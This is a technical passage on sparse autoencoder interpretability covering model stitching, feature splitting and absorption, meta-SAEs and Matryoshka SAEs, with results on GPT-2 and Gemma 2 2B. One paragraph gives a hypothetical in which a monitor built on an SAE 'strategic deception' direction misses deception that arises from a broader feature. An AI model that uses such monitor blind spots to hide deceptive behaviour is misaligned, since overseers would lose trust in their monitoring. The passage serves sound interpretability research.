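AlexNet, the original network in their experiment, got 43% of test images wrong. A hybrid with no stitching layer got more than 99% wrong. With a trained stitching layer, taking the first convolutional layer from another network left the error at 43%. Taking all five convolutional layers raised it to 50% if the other network was trained on the same kind of images, and to 65% if it was trained to recognise places.

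Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, explain that a stitching layer is necessary because connecting two networks directly fails even if they differ only in the order of their neurons. A powerful stitching layer could learn to turn any representation into any other, so they kept it simple and checked that an untrained network still stitched badly. They also found that the first layers of a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. A symmetric similarity score cannot show which of two representations is better.

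A trained stitching layer can still give misleading results. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) got high accuracy when they fed the output of a late layer of one small network into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the stitching layer produced a different representation that happened to give similar results.

Two SAEs trained on the same layer need no stitching layer, because their encoders take the same activations as input and their decoders output to the same space. A latent can therefore move from one dictionary to the other with its decoder direction unchanged, and the order of the latents does not affect their sum. With no trained layer to correct mismatches, a stitched SAE can work only if its latents fit together.

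### Adding one latent

Leask and colleagues stitch two SAEs by choosing a set of latents $L_0$ from the first and $L_1$ from the second, and adding up their contributions:

$$\hat{x} = \alpha b_0 + (1-\alpha)\, b_1 + \sum_{i \in L_0} f_{0,i}(x)\, d_{0,i} + \sum_{j \in L_1} f_{1,j}(x)\, d_{1,j}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|L_0|}{|L_0| + |L_1|}$$

Each latent keeps its own code and decoder direction. The stitched dictionary's offset is an average of the two original offsets, $b_0$ and $b_1$, weighted by the number of latents from each SAE. For example, if we add 657 latents to a dictionary of 768, the first offset gets a weight of 0.54. The weighting hardly matters, because the offsets of different SAEs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 and almost the same length.

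A short calculation shows what adding a single latent does. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the small SAE fails to reconstruct. A new latent with code $f$ and a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the squared error by

$$\lVert r - f d \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d)$$

The error falls only if $r \cdot d$ is more than half of $f$, so more than half of what the latent adds must have been missing from the reconstruction. If an identical latent in the small SAE already supplies this contribution, $r \cdot d$ is close to zero, and the error rises by about $f^2$ because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

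Leask and colleagues use this difference to sort the larger dictionary's latents into two types. Novel latents add information that the smaller dictionary lacks, which lowers the error. Reconstruction latents re-describe something the smaller dictionary already covers, so adding them raises the error.

Testing every combination of latents is infeasible, since a dictionary of 1,536 latents has $2^{1536}$ subsets. As a proxy, Leask and colleagues call a latent novel if its highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold. They chose the threshold by adding latents one at a time and checking how the error changed. For GPT-2, latents with a maximum cosine similarity below about 0.7 tended to lower the error, and the others tended to raise it. For Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was about 0.4.

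The GPT-2 threshold is close to what the calculation predicts. Suppose an activation contains $f d$, and the small SAE approximates this part as well as it can with one latent whose cosine with $d$ is $c$. The error left along $d$ is $f(1 - c^2)$, so adding the new latent changes the squared error by $f^2(2c^2 - 1)$. The new latent therefore reduces the error when $c$ is below 0.71.

The threshold should be lower when several latents each cover part of $d$. If three perpendicular latents each have a cosine of 0.41 with $d$, they can together cover half of its squared length, which is again the break-even point. This may be why the Gemma threshold is lower, although nobody has tested this explanation.

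The proxy also relies on latents with similar directions having similar codes. This isn't guaranteed, but it seems to hold fairly well here. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5 in the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents fired.

### Swapping connected groups

Reconstruction latents can still enter the smaller dictionary if they replace the latents they duplicate. To decide which latents to exchange, Leask and colleagues draw a bipartite graph that links a latent in the small dictionary to one in the large dictionary if their decoder cosine is above the threshold. They then swap each connected group as a whole, including latents linked only through other latents.

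In the coloured-shape example, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just above the threshold of 0.7. "Blue" also links to "blue circle" and "blue triangle", and "square" links to the other two coloured squares. Following all the links puts the six latents from the smaller dictionary and the nine from the larger one in a single group. Replacing the six with the nine keeps the reconstruction perfect and reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

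A threshold of 0.72 would remove every link, and all nine combinations would count as novel although none adds information. Adding them to the six original latents would double the reconstruction of every coloured shape, raising the squared error from 0 to 2. The error test would catch the mistake in this example, but the cosine proxy alone would miss it because it measures similarity only to the nearest latent, and several latents can together fully reconstruct a direction that none of them is close to.

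### From 768 latents to 12,288

Leask and colleagues used eight GPT-2 SAEs, all trained on layer 8 with 300 million tokens and the same sparsity penalty, and two Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Model | Width | Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| GPT-2 | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
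| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| GPT-2 | 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| GPT-2 | 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 |
| GPT-2 | 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| GPT-2 | 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 | 0.985 |

The last column would be 1 if the model predicted text as well from the reconstructions as from the real activations, and 0 if it did no better than with the activations set to zero.

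They then moved from the GPT-2 dictionary of width 768 to the one of width 12,288 by doubling the width four times. Each doubling first adds the novel latents one by one, which lowers the error on average but makes more latents active. It then swaps the connected groups, which lowers the error further on average and reduces the number of active latents. A similar path connects the two Gemma dictionaries.

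The overall fall in error is expected, because swapping the last group turns the stitched SAE into essentially the larger SAE, whose error is known to be lower. The split between the two steps is more informative. The error falls by 0.50 between widths 768 and 1,536. Adding all the novel latents lowers the error by almost 10%, or about 0.27, and the swaps account for the remaining 0.23 or so. Nearly half of the improvement therefore comes from latents that supposedly re-describe what the smaller dictionary already covers.

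The average change in error differs from the effect of a typical swap. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, an earlier workshop version, describes the error as falling monotonically along the path. The appendix of the 2025 paper reports that swapping a group generally raises the error, though it almost always reduces the number of active latents. The average and the typical swap could both be as reported if a few swaps lower the error a lot. The order of swaps may also matter, because the larger dictionary's reconstruction latents were trained alongside its novel latents and may fit better once those are in place.

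### What the smaller dictionary misses

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) have no counterpart in the smallest one at a cosine threshold of 0.7. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary have cosines of about 0.3.

If this latent captures something that the smaller dictionary lacks, the smaller dictionary should do especially badly on text where the latent is active. Leask and colleagues compared the reconstruction errors:

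| Width | "Make sure" latent inactive | "Make sure" latent active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs less accurately than average, with error increasing by 22% in the smaller SAE and 13% in the larger one. The increase in the smaller SAE therefore does not by itself show that a feature is missing. The difference between the two increases is better evidence. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 latents.

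Some latents would lack a counterpart even if the widths were equal. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above 0.7, so about 6% would have counted as novel. The difference between 6% and 43% is strong evidence that width matters for these SAEs.

That baseline will not hold for all dictionaries. In the large Llama dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared, most latents had no counterpart in a dictionary trained with a different seed. Their test is stricter, but the result suggests that many latents in a large dictionary could look novel because of the seed rather than the width. A study of width at that scale would first need to compare dictionaries of equal width.

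### Splitting, merging and new information

The connected groups and the novel latents show three ways in which a wider dictionary relates to a narrower one.

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, with one responding to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ASCII text.

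Latents can also merge. Some reconstruction latents have high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" does with "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues take this as a sign that the sparsity penalty has combined simpler latents. They test the idea with meta-latents, which break a latent's direction into parts.

Finally, a latent can carry information that no latent in the smaller dictionary provides. "Make sure" seems to be an example. Leask and colleagues also cite Templeton, who found that a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

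For simple splits, the links in the graph can be read as a family tree, with a broad parent in the small dictionary and its narrow children in the large one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports two latents in one Gemma Scope SAE for words that start with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. Together they still cover the broad feature, and a researcher can easily recognise them as a pair.

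### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a less orderly kind of splitting, which they call feature absorption. A latent appears to track a broad feature but doesn't activate on some inputs that clearly have it, because a more specific latent supplies the broad feature's direction on those inputs instead.

One SAE that Chanin and colleagues studied had a latent for words that start with S. It fired on most of these words, but on "short" a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it greatly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before ablating it, the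 ablation no longer had a significant effect.

An experiment reproduced absorption with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 had a decoder direction that combined both features.

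The L1 penalty explains this result. Using one combined latent when both features are present reduces the penalty in the same way as replacing "blue" and "square" with "blue square". Here, though, the broad latent remains in the dictionary but doesn't activate on some inputs that contain its feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They estimated its rate from words whose first letter a linear classifier could identify. They counted a word as a case of absorption if none of the latents for that letter fired and a single other latent clearly carried the letter's effect. This probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. The rate rose with width and sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports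 mean rates of up to about 0.35 in a broader set of dictionaries.

Absorption makes the sorting of latents unreliable. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for dogs, and a larger one has a latent for dogs other than labradors and another for labradors. If "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular directions of equal length, the large dictionary's labrador latent points halfway between them. Its cosine with the small dictionary's dog latent is 0.71, so it counts as a reconstruction latent even though the small dictionary has no information about labradors. Adding it alone to the small dictionary doesn't change the size of the error, because it supplies the missing labrador direction but adds the dog direction a second time. Swapping the small dictionary's dog latent for both of the large dictionary's latents removes the error. Swaps can therefore add new information, which may be one reason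 they account for nearly half of the improvement between widths 768 and 1,536.

The "short" latent shows the opposite problem. Its cosine with the letter direction is probably too low for the graph to link it to a "starts with S" latent in a smaller dictionary. If it had no other close counterpart, it would count as novel. Adding it would then duplicate the letter information on the word "short", and the graph would not show the overlap.

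The surviving broad latent is also misleading, because the dog latents in the two dictionaries have a decoder cosine of 1, but only the small dictionary's latent fires on labradors.

Comparing codes can reveal this gap. Suvorikova and colleagues apply their optimal-transport method to a simplified case of absorption with only the two latents on each side. If the broad latent loses 30% of its total squared code to the specific one, the best transport plan sends 70% of the broad latent's weight to the surviving broad latent and 30% to the absorbing latent. In a full dictionary, other latents can also receive some of this weight, so the shares are harder to interpret.

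Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that splitting and absorption both follow from the training objective. He proves that with an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while another is firing. For example, a "labrador" latent cannot coexist with a "dog" latent that fires on every dog, so the dictionary must either split "dog" into separate breeds (splitting) or leave labradors out of the "dog" latent (absorption).

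Real SAEs seem to satisfy this rule on familiar data. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 and found no violations. He did find violations when he ran the same SAE on French text or code, where a latent that was independent of another in English could become a strict subset of it. The theory applies to ideal dictionaries rather than to particular encoders, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Still, it implies that the lack of a hierarchy in a dictionary is poor evidence that the network has none.

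### Does a lower error reveal a missing feature?

Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, meaning that part of their error comes from omitting whole features and not just from having imprecise versions of others. This is a stronger claim than that they lose some information, which can be shown without stitching, since even the widest GPT-2 dictionary has a reconstruction error of 1.14. The "make sure" latent is good evidence for the stronger claim because it has a clear meaning, no close counterpart, and a measurable effect on the inputs where it fires.

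The evidence for the other novel latents is less direct. Adding latents also makes more of them active on each input, and activating more latents can usually lower an SAE's error even at the same width. A fairer test would compare the stitched dictionary with a small one retrained at a lower sparsity penalty, so that both have the same number of active latents.

A wider dictionary can also lower its training loss without finding any new feature. The review describes an example by Makelov and colleagues in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. Dorrell explains that because combined latents reduce the loss, the best dictionary of unlimited width has a separate latent for every direction in which data points lie.

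Curved features create a similar problem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that extra latents kept lowering the loss slightly by dividing the circle into smaller arcs. An SAE might therefore use its latents on a common curved feature instead of on rare features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. But the problem may not arise in practice. When the artificial points also varied in distance from the origin, the loss stopped improving early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real networks.

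The cosine threshold helps avoid mistaking these finer divisions for new features. At a threshold of 0.7, if a small dictionary covers a circle with four evenly spaced latents, any further latent in the plane counts as reconstruction. The threshold helps less in higher dimensions. If six latents lie along the positive and negative axes of a three-dimensional space, a further latent's maximum cosine similarity with them can be as low as 0.58, so it would count as novel.

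Besides being incomplete, narrow dictionaries have distorted latents, which adding more latents does not repair. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent, because reconstructing several features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. Suppose a single latent has to represent dogs, and half of the dogs are labradors. The direction with the lowest error has a cosine of 0.85 with "dog" and 0.53 with "labrador". A pure "labrador" latent from a wider dictionary would correctly count as novel, but stitching it in would leave the mixed latent unchanged, so the labrador direction would be partly counted twice.

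The exact number of novel latents is not very meaningful because it depends on the choice of threshold. The maximum cosines between the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries form a cluster near 1 and a long tail, with no obvious dividing point, and moving the threshold would change the count of 657. The counts for GPT-2 and Gemma are not directly comparable because their thresholds differ. The general conclusion depends less on the threshold, because many latents lower the error when tested one at a time.

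Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Their stitching ends at 12,288 latents for GPT-2 and 32,768 for Gemma, while Gao and colleagues' largest SAE has 16 million. A larger test could use the *Gemma Scope* (2024) SAEs made for studying feature splitting, whose widths double from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents with matching sparsity settings.

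A lower reconstruction error also doesn't show that the network uses the added information. The prediction loss recovered rises with width, but it is measured on whole dictionaries, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of their novel latents. Leask and colleagues also ran two kinds of benchmark on whole dictionaries. The first used single latents to detect known properties of text, such as a review's sentiment, and the effect of width varied by dataset. The second, Targeted Probe Perturbation, measures whether ablating the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact, and scores tended to fall as width increased. That trend is doubtful evidence because Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the benchmark fails several reliability checks, and advises against using it. A more direct test would ablate the novel latents in the larger dictionary, starting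 with the "make sure" latent, and measure how much GPT-2's predictions change on the texts where those latents fire.

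## Learning a dictionary over another dictionary's latents

In the stitching experiments by Leask and colleagues, some latents in the wider dictionaries seemed to merge several latents from the narrower ones. A meta-dictionary, or meta-SAE, is a more direct way to test whether a latent is a combination of others. It is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of a finished SAE, and its entries, called meta-latents, are directions that many latents share. A latent that is close to a sum of a few meta-latents may not be atomic.

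### Training on directions instead of activations

A meta-SAE has the same structure as any other SAE, but its training needs no text. Its examples are the decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of the original dictionary, and it approximates each one as

$$d_i \approx a + \sum_k g_{ik}\, m_k$$

Here $a$ is a fixed offset, $m_k$ is the direction of meta-latent $k$, and $g_{ik}$ is a nonnegative code that is zero for most meta-latents.

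Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, or one meta-latent for every 21 latents. On average, four meta-latents were active per latent. The dictionary's 49,152 decoder directions are very few training examples for an SAE, so the researchers trained on them for 2,000 epochs. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of these directions.

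This is far above chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would rebuild only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and training the directions would raise that figure only somewhat. A fairer baseline would use random directions concentrated in the same parts of the space as real latents, and it would probably score higher.

As a translation, though, 55% is poor. It corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.74 between a latent's direction and its reconstruction, just above the lenient matching threshold of 0.7. Under Li's layer rule, which allows an error of at most 0.25, a typical latent's reconstruction could not replace the latent, because the error would be about 0.45 even with identical codes.

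The translation also makes the description of an activation less sparse. If we replace every decoder direction with its reconstruction, meta-latent $k$ has the coefficient $\sum_i f_i(x)\, g_{ik}$. The GPT-2 dictionary has about 42 active latents per input, so with four meta-latents each, up to about 170 meta-latents could be active, whereas an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents uses 42 to describe the same activations.

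### The parts of "Einstein"

One latent in the GPT-2 dictionary responds to references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a forum post that preceded the paper by Leask and colleagues, list its meta-latents next to the most similar latents in an ordinary SAE of width 3,072:

| Meta-latents of "Einstein" | Code | Nearest latents in the ordinary SAE | Cosine |
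|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Economics, mathematics or physics | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.25 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

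The meta-latents are all relevant to Einstein, but they do not define him. One is for electricity, although he worked on relativity and quantum mechanics, and another is for the initial E, which is a property of his name. Other decompositions are even looser. The rugby latent includes references to Ireland, and the latent for the Android operating system includes Californian cities. These parts look more like associations in the training text than components of a concept.

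The codes also leave much of the latent unexplained. If the six meta-latents were perpendicular, they would account for 37% of its squared length, though positive overlaps between them would raise this figure.

Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions more systematically with a multiple-choice task. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activates it, and an explanation of each meta-latent from the latents that use it. GPT-4o-mini then had to pick a latent's explanation from five options, given only the explanations of that latent's meta-latents. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

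The test shows that meta-latents are usually related to the latent they rebuild, but not that they cover its meaning. The four wrong options were explanations of random latents, so one fitting meta-latent, such as "German", would often be enough to pick out the right one. The explanation of each meta-latent also drew on the latent being tested, but this leak is probably small because an average meta-latent helps rebuild about 85 latents.

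### Meta-latents resemble the latents of a narrower SAE

The two halves of the Einstein table share four themes, and this similarity is general. Many meta-latents have a close counterpart in the ordinary SAE of width 3,072, more than in the wide dictionary that supplied the training examples. Bussmann and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar decoder direction from four ordinary SAEs of widths 768 to 6,144, then retrained the encoder, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. Latents from narrower dictionaries can therefore serve as parts of latents from a wider one, which supports the idea that widening a dictionary combines features that narrower dictionaries represent separately.

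Although the two kinds of dictionary have very similar latents, they group the wide dictionary's latents differently. Bussmann and colleagues linked two of the wide dictionary's latents if they shared a meta-latent. They then made a second set of the same number of links, this time between latents that were similar to the same latent in the ordinary SAE. Only about 29% of the links were in both sets.

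One likely reason, which a reader of the post pointed out, is that the two kinds of SAE weight concepts differently. Common concepts appear far more often than rare ones in an ordinary SAE's training data, while every decoder direction appears equally often in a meta-SAE's. The meta-SAE should therefore be more precise about rare concepts and less precise about common ones. The research team replied that meta-SAEs should also favour features that split a lot, since these help reconstruct many latents.

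A second meta-SAE, trained on eight GPT-2 dictionaries at once, describes latents from dictionaries of different widths with the same set of meta-latents. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" uses one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next wider dictionary, it splits into seven latents. Most of these keep that meta-latent and add others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for verbs that open a command. Feature splitting here seems to add more specific meta-latents to a shared one. Bussmann and colleagues suspect that the training set partly causes this pattern, because directions from the narrow dictionaries recur in the wider ones, which makes the meta-SAE more likely to give them their own meta-latents.

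### Six directions make nine, but nine do not make six

The coloured shapes show what a perfect decomposition would look like, and why it may work in only one direction. With perpendicular colour and shape directions of length 1, each of the nine combined directions is a sum of two simple ones:

$$d_{\text{blue square}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})$$

A meta-SAE with six meta-latents, two of them active at a time, could therefore rebuild all nine directions exactly.

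The reverse translation fails because no weighted sum of the nine combined directions equals "blue", even with negative weights. Each combined direction contains equal amounts of colour and shape, so in any weighted sum of them, the colour coefficients and the shape coefficients have the same total. For "blue" alone, the totals are 1 and 0. The argument requires only that the six simple directions are linearly independent.

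The nine can express how blue differs from other colours. The average of blue circle, blue square and blue triangle, before scaling to length 1, is blue plus the average shape. The average of all nine is the average colour plus the average shape. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the shapes:

$$d_{\text{blue}} - \tfrac13\,(d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{green}} + d_{\text{blue}}) = \tfrac{\sqrt2}{9}\Big(2\sum_{\text{3 blue}} d_j - \sum_{\text{6 others}} d_j\Big)$$

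This requires negative weights, but SAE codes cannot be negative. The best approximation to "blue" itself from the nine captures five sixths of its squared length if negative weights are allowed, and three quarters if they are not.

The codes translate in the opposite direction, from combinations to simple features. On each coloured shape, the code of "blue" is the sum of the codes of the three blue combinations, divided by $\sqrt2$. But no weighted sum of the six simple codes gives the code of "blue square". Any such sum has the same total over a blue square and a red circle as over a blue circle and a red square, because both pairs contain the same colours and shapes. The code of "blue square" totals $\sqrt2$ over the first pair and 0 over the second. Computing it requires a nonlinear function that is positive only when blue and square occur together, such as $\sqrt2\,\max(0, f_{\text{blue}}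 + f_{\text{square}} - 1)$.

On the original data, each dictionary's codes thus determine the other's. The dictionaries differ on inputs absent from that data, such as a patch of blue with no shape. The six latents can rebuild that patch exactly, but the nine latents miss at least a quarter of its squared length. A translation that works in only one direction can reveal a difference between dictionaries that reconstruction error on the training data does not show.

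Even a perfect meta-SAE might not find "blue" and "square". If we add the same vector to all three colours and subtract it from all three shapes, every sum of a colour and a shape stays the same. If that vector is the average shape, for example, the six parts become "blue plus the average shape", "square minus the average shape" and so on, and they rebuild the nine directions equally well with two active at a time. The nine sums determine how the colours differ from each other and how the shapes differ from each other, but not the colour and shape vectors themselves.

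### Does decomposability show that latents are not atomic?

Bussmann and colleagues attribute the Einstein latent to features occurring together. When a language model processes Einstein's name, it probably also represents the features "German", "scientist" and "famous person". Because these features always occur with Einstein, the sparsest dictionary has one latent that adds them all. EleutherAI, the group behind Paulo and Belrose's work on seeds, takes the meta-SAE results as a sign that SAE features can be somewhat arbitrary. If several ways of bundling features give a similar loss, different training runs could learn different bundles.

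This explanation is compatible with the network having its own Einstein feature. The latent could be the sum of the German, scientist and celebrity directions and one direction unique to Einstein. The meta-SAE has only one meta-latent for every 21 latents, so it would probably not use one for a part that occurs in a single latent, and the unique part would stay in the unexplained 45%. That remainder could also contain noise or smaller parts that many latents share. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may decompose further.

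Bussmann and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the true atoms. Meta-latents may themselves be common combinations of atoms, and a meta-SAE as wide as the original SAE would learn the same latents again. They would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. They also do not expect a series of meta-SAEs, each trained on the last, to reach ever more basic units.

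A reader of the post questioned whether being able to decompose a dictionary shows that anything is wrong with it. The reader suggested that even an ideal dictionary might allow a smaller, lossy meta-SAE if the dictionary contained rare properties that the meta-SAE could drop with little increase in error. A member of the team replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but was unsure whether such a dictionary is possible or desirable.

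There is reason to think that a faithful dictionary would have structure. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the positions of feature directions carry information that is probably important for the network's computation, citing the circular arrangement of the days of the week as an example. The interpretability company Goodfire likewise says that straight lines are not the basic units of all of a network's representations.

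If seven latents for the days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle, three meta-latents could reconstruct them all exactly, just as three latents can reconstruct a circle of activations. Every day would then be decomposable by the meta-SAE's standard because the days lie on a circle. Wednesday would still not be made of two other concepts in the way that a blue square is made of blue and square. Sparse decomposability is therefore evidence of shared geometry, which can have causes other than composition.

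### A sum of directions and the network's computation

The way a direction can be written can also differ from the way the network uses it. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives the hypothetical example of a model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. An SAE finds a "strategic deception" direction because deceptive moves in those games happen to cluster, but the model relies on a broader "power dynamics" feature. Monitoring the SAE's direction would miss deception that arises elsewhere from the broader feature. Similarly, a meta-latent is useful for compressing a list of directions but may have no role in the network.

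*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can make the contributions of different latents reinforce or suppress one another. It proposes to measure this by removing different subsets of contributions and comparing each subset's joint effect with the sum of the individual effects.

Even a single neuron can respond to a combination of two features as a unit when the combined direction is exactly the sum of the two features' directions. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\max(0, \text{blue} + \text{square} - 1)$, where blue and square are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. On a blue square it outputs 1. Removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1, so the individual effects add up to 2, but removing both also lowers the output by only 1.

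An editing experiment by Bussmann and colleagues is the best evidence that meta-latents correspond to something the network uses. The GPT-2 dictionary has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent made the model give Tokyo the country, language, continent and currency of Paris. Editing the meta-latents allowed more selective changes. When the researchers removed the meta-latents for city references, names starting with T and references to Japan, and added one for features of Romance languages, the model preferred French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

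The attributes were far from cleanly separated. The model favoured Japan over France as Tokyo's country by about 325 to 1 before the edit and by less than 3 to 1 afterwards. Bussmann and colleagues found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and some combinations of attributes could not be reached. One meta-latent, described as representing words containing "us", moved Tokyo to France, which that description does not explain well. The researchers call the experiment an informal case study, and it covered only a few cities.

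Whether a latent is atomic may also depend on the purpose. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines an atomic unit as one that an explanation uses directly, without dividing it further at the chosen level of detail. An Einstein latent could be atomic in an explanation of how a model answers questions about physicists, but not in one of how it handles nationality. Zhang and Wang add that their criteria for a good dictionary are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with the units.

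The GPT-2 results are good evidence that the latents of a wide SAE are not independent units, because the latents share parts that people can often recognise. The results are weaker evidence that these parts are more basic than the latents, and even weaker evidence that the network computes with them. They therefore support a narrower conclusion than "SAE latents are not atomic".

### Measuring composition in Matryoshka SAEs

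Researchers can also use meta-SAEs to compare training methods. If one dictionary's latents have less in common with each other than another's do, a meta-SAE should explain less of their variance. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison to test a design meant to prevent splitting, absorption and composition.

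A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times with growing parts of one dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the main loss is

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of widths. On Gemma 2 2B, the list was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first latents count in every term, so they have to be useful without help from the later ones, which can specialise.

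Suppose a Matryoshka SAE for the coloured shapes has a first group of six latents, followed by nine more. If "blue" and "square" are in the first group and both fire on a blue square, the error is zero in both terms of the loss. If only a "blue square" latent in the second group fires, the first group reconstructs nothing, and its error is 2. The loss therefore keeps the simple latents active. But if the first group had nine latents, they could represent the nine combinations without any error, so whether the loss keeps the simple latents active depends on the chosen group widths.

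With 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma explained 70% of the variance, slightly less than the 72% of a standard BatchTopK SAE. Its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE, and it needed one latent per initial letter instead of three. The nested losses lengthened training by about 50%.

For the meta-SAE comparison, Bussmann and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 36,864 latents and gave each meta-SAE a quarter as many meta-latents, with four active on average. At the largest width, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the standard SAE's decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's. This share rose with width for the standard SAEs and stayed roughly constant for the Matryoshka SAE, as we would expect if wider standard SAEs learn more combinations.

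The 55% matches the earlier GPT-2 result only by coincidence, because that meta-SAE had far fewer meta-latents relative to the dictionary. These shares are comparable only when such settings are equal. A low share is also ambiguous, since a dictionary of random directions would have a lower share than either type of SAE. The Matryoshka result is convincing mainly because absorption also fell.

Bussmann and colleagues also report a simpler measure, the average of each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent in the same dictionary. It is 0.5 for the nine coloured shapes and 0 for the six simple latents, and it was lower for Matryoshka SAEs than for standard ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it for the same purpose. Like the meta-SAE, this measure cannot distinguish combinations from neighbouring points on a curve.

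### Penalising latents that are easy to decompose

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns the measurement into a training signal. His method trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalises the SAE for every direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of $d_i$, the penalty and the new loss are

$$p_i = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

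The penalty is 1 for a perfectly rebuilt direction and falls as the error grows, at a rate set by $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length 1, the penalty is about 0.64 when the error is 0.45, and 0.37 when the meta-SAE rebuilds nothing. Training alternates between ten steps that update the SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps that train the meta-SAE on the new directions.

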